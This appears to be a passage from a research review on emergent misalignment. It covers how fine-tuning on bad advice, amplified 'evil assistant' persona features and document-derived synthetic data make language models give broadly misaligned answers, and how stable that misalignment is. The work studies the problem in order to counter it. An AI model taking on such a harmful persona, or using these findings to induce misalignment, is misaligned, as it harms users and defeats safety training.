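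Some of the variation in alignment scores between test questions is unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning, and these predicted 20–50% of the variation in scores afterwards. An attribution method that considers only training examples would not account for this variation.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable broad misalignment is. A few aligned examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but this depended on surface features of the data. When the researchers evened out these features without changing the meaning, models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. The researchers found no reproducible shift in internal representations that predicted when misalignment would begin. Without a clear transition, stagewise attribution is harder to apply.

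### Tracing the persona back to pretraining

A popular explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model learned during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the view that such personas form early, since trait directions taken from early pretraining checkpoints could still steer the fully trained model.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of document behind these personas. They fine-tuned four open models on good and bad advice and used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active after the bad advice. They then amplified individual features in the aligned models to see which ones caused misalignment. Amplifying one feature in Gemma 3 27B, related to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, made 62% of answers misaligned,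 compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

Next, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the harmful features. Many of the top documents described fictional villains, domination or manipulation, while others shared only a mocking or cynical tone.

This ranking doesn't show that the documents created the features. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used an open collection as a proxy. The models may never have seen these documents. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to form it. A causal test would require pretraining models with and without such text, as Tice and colleagues did for text about AI.

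Vetter and colleagues instead tested whether fine-tuning on the documents would cause misalignment. They first turned human-written documents into answers to suitable prompts, keeping the original content and tone. The highest misalignment rate after training on these was 4.6%, and 32% of the answers in that case were incoherent. They then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on these gave a misalignment rate of 10.4%, with just under 10% of answers incoherent. Synthetic examples based on random documents gave only 4.0%. Both the content of the documents and the way it was presented therefore affected the misalignment rate.

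As far as they know, every earlier demonstration of emergent misalignment used synthetic data or reinforcement learning. However, Zhang and colleagues report broad misalignment after fine-tuning on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The data was already in question-and-answer form, which suggests that this format may matter more than whether a machine wrote the text. The two studies graded answers differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. The forum's highest-voted answers also caused some misalignment, though less than the lowest-voted ones. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training, regardless of data quality.
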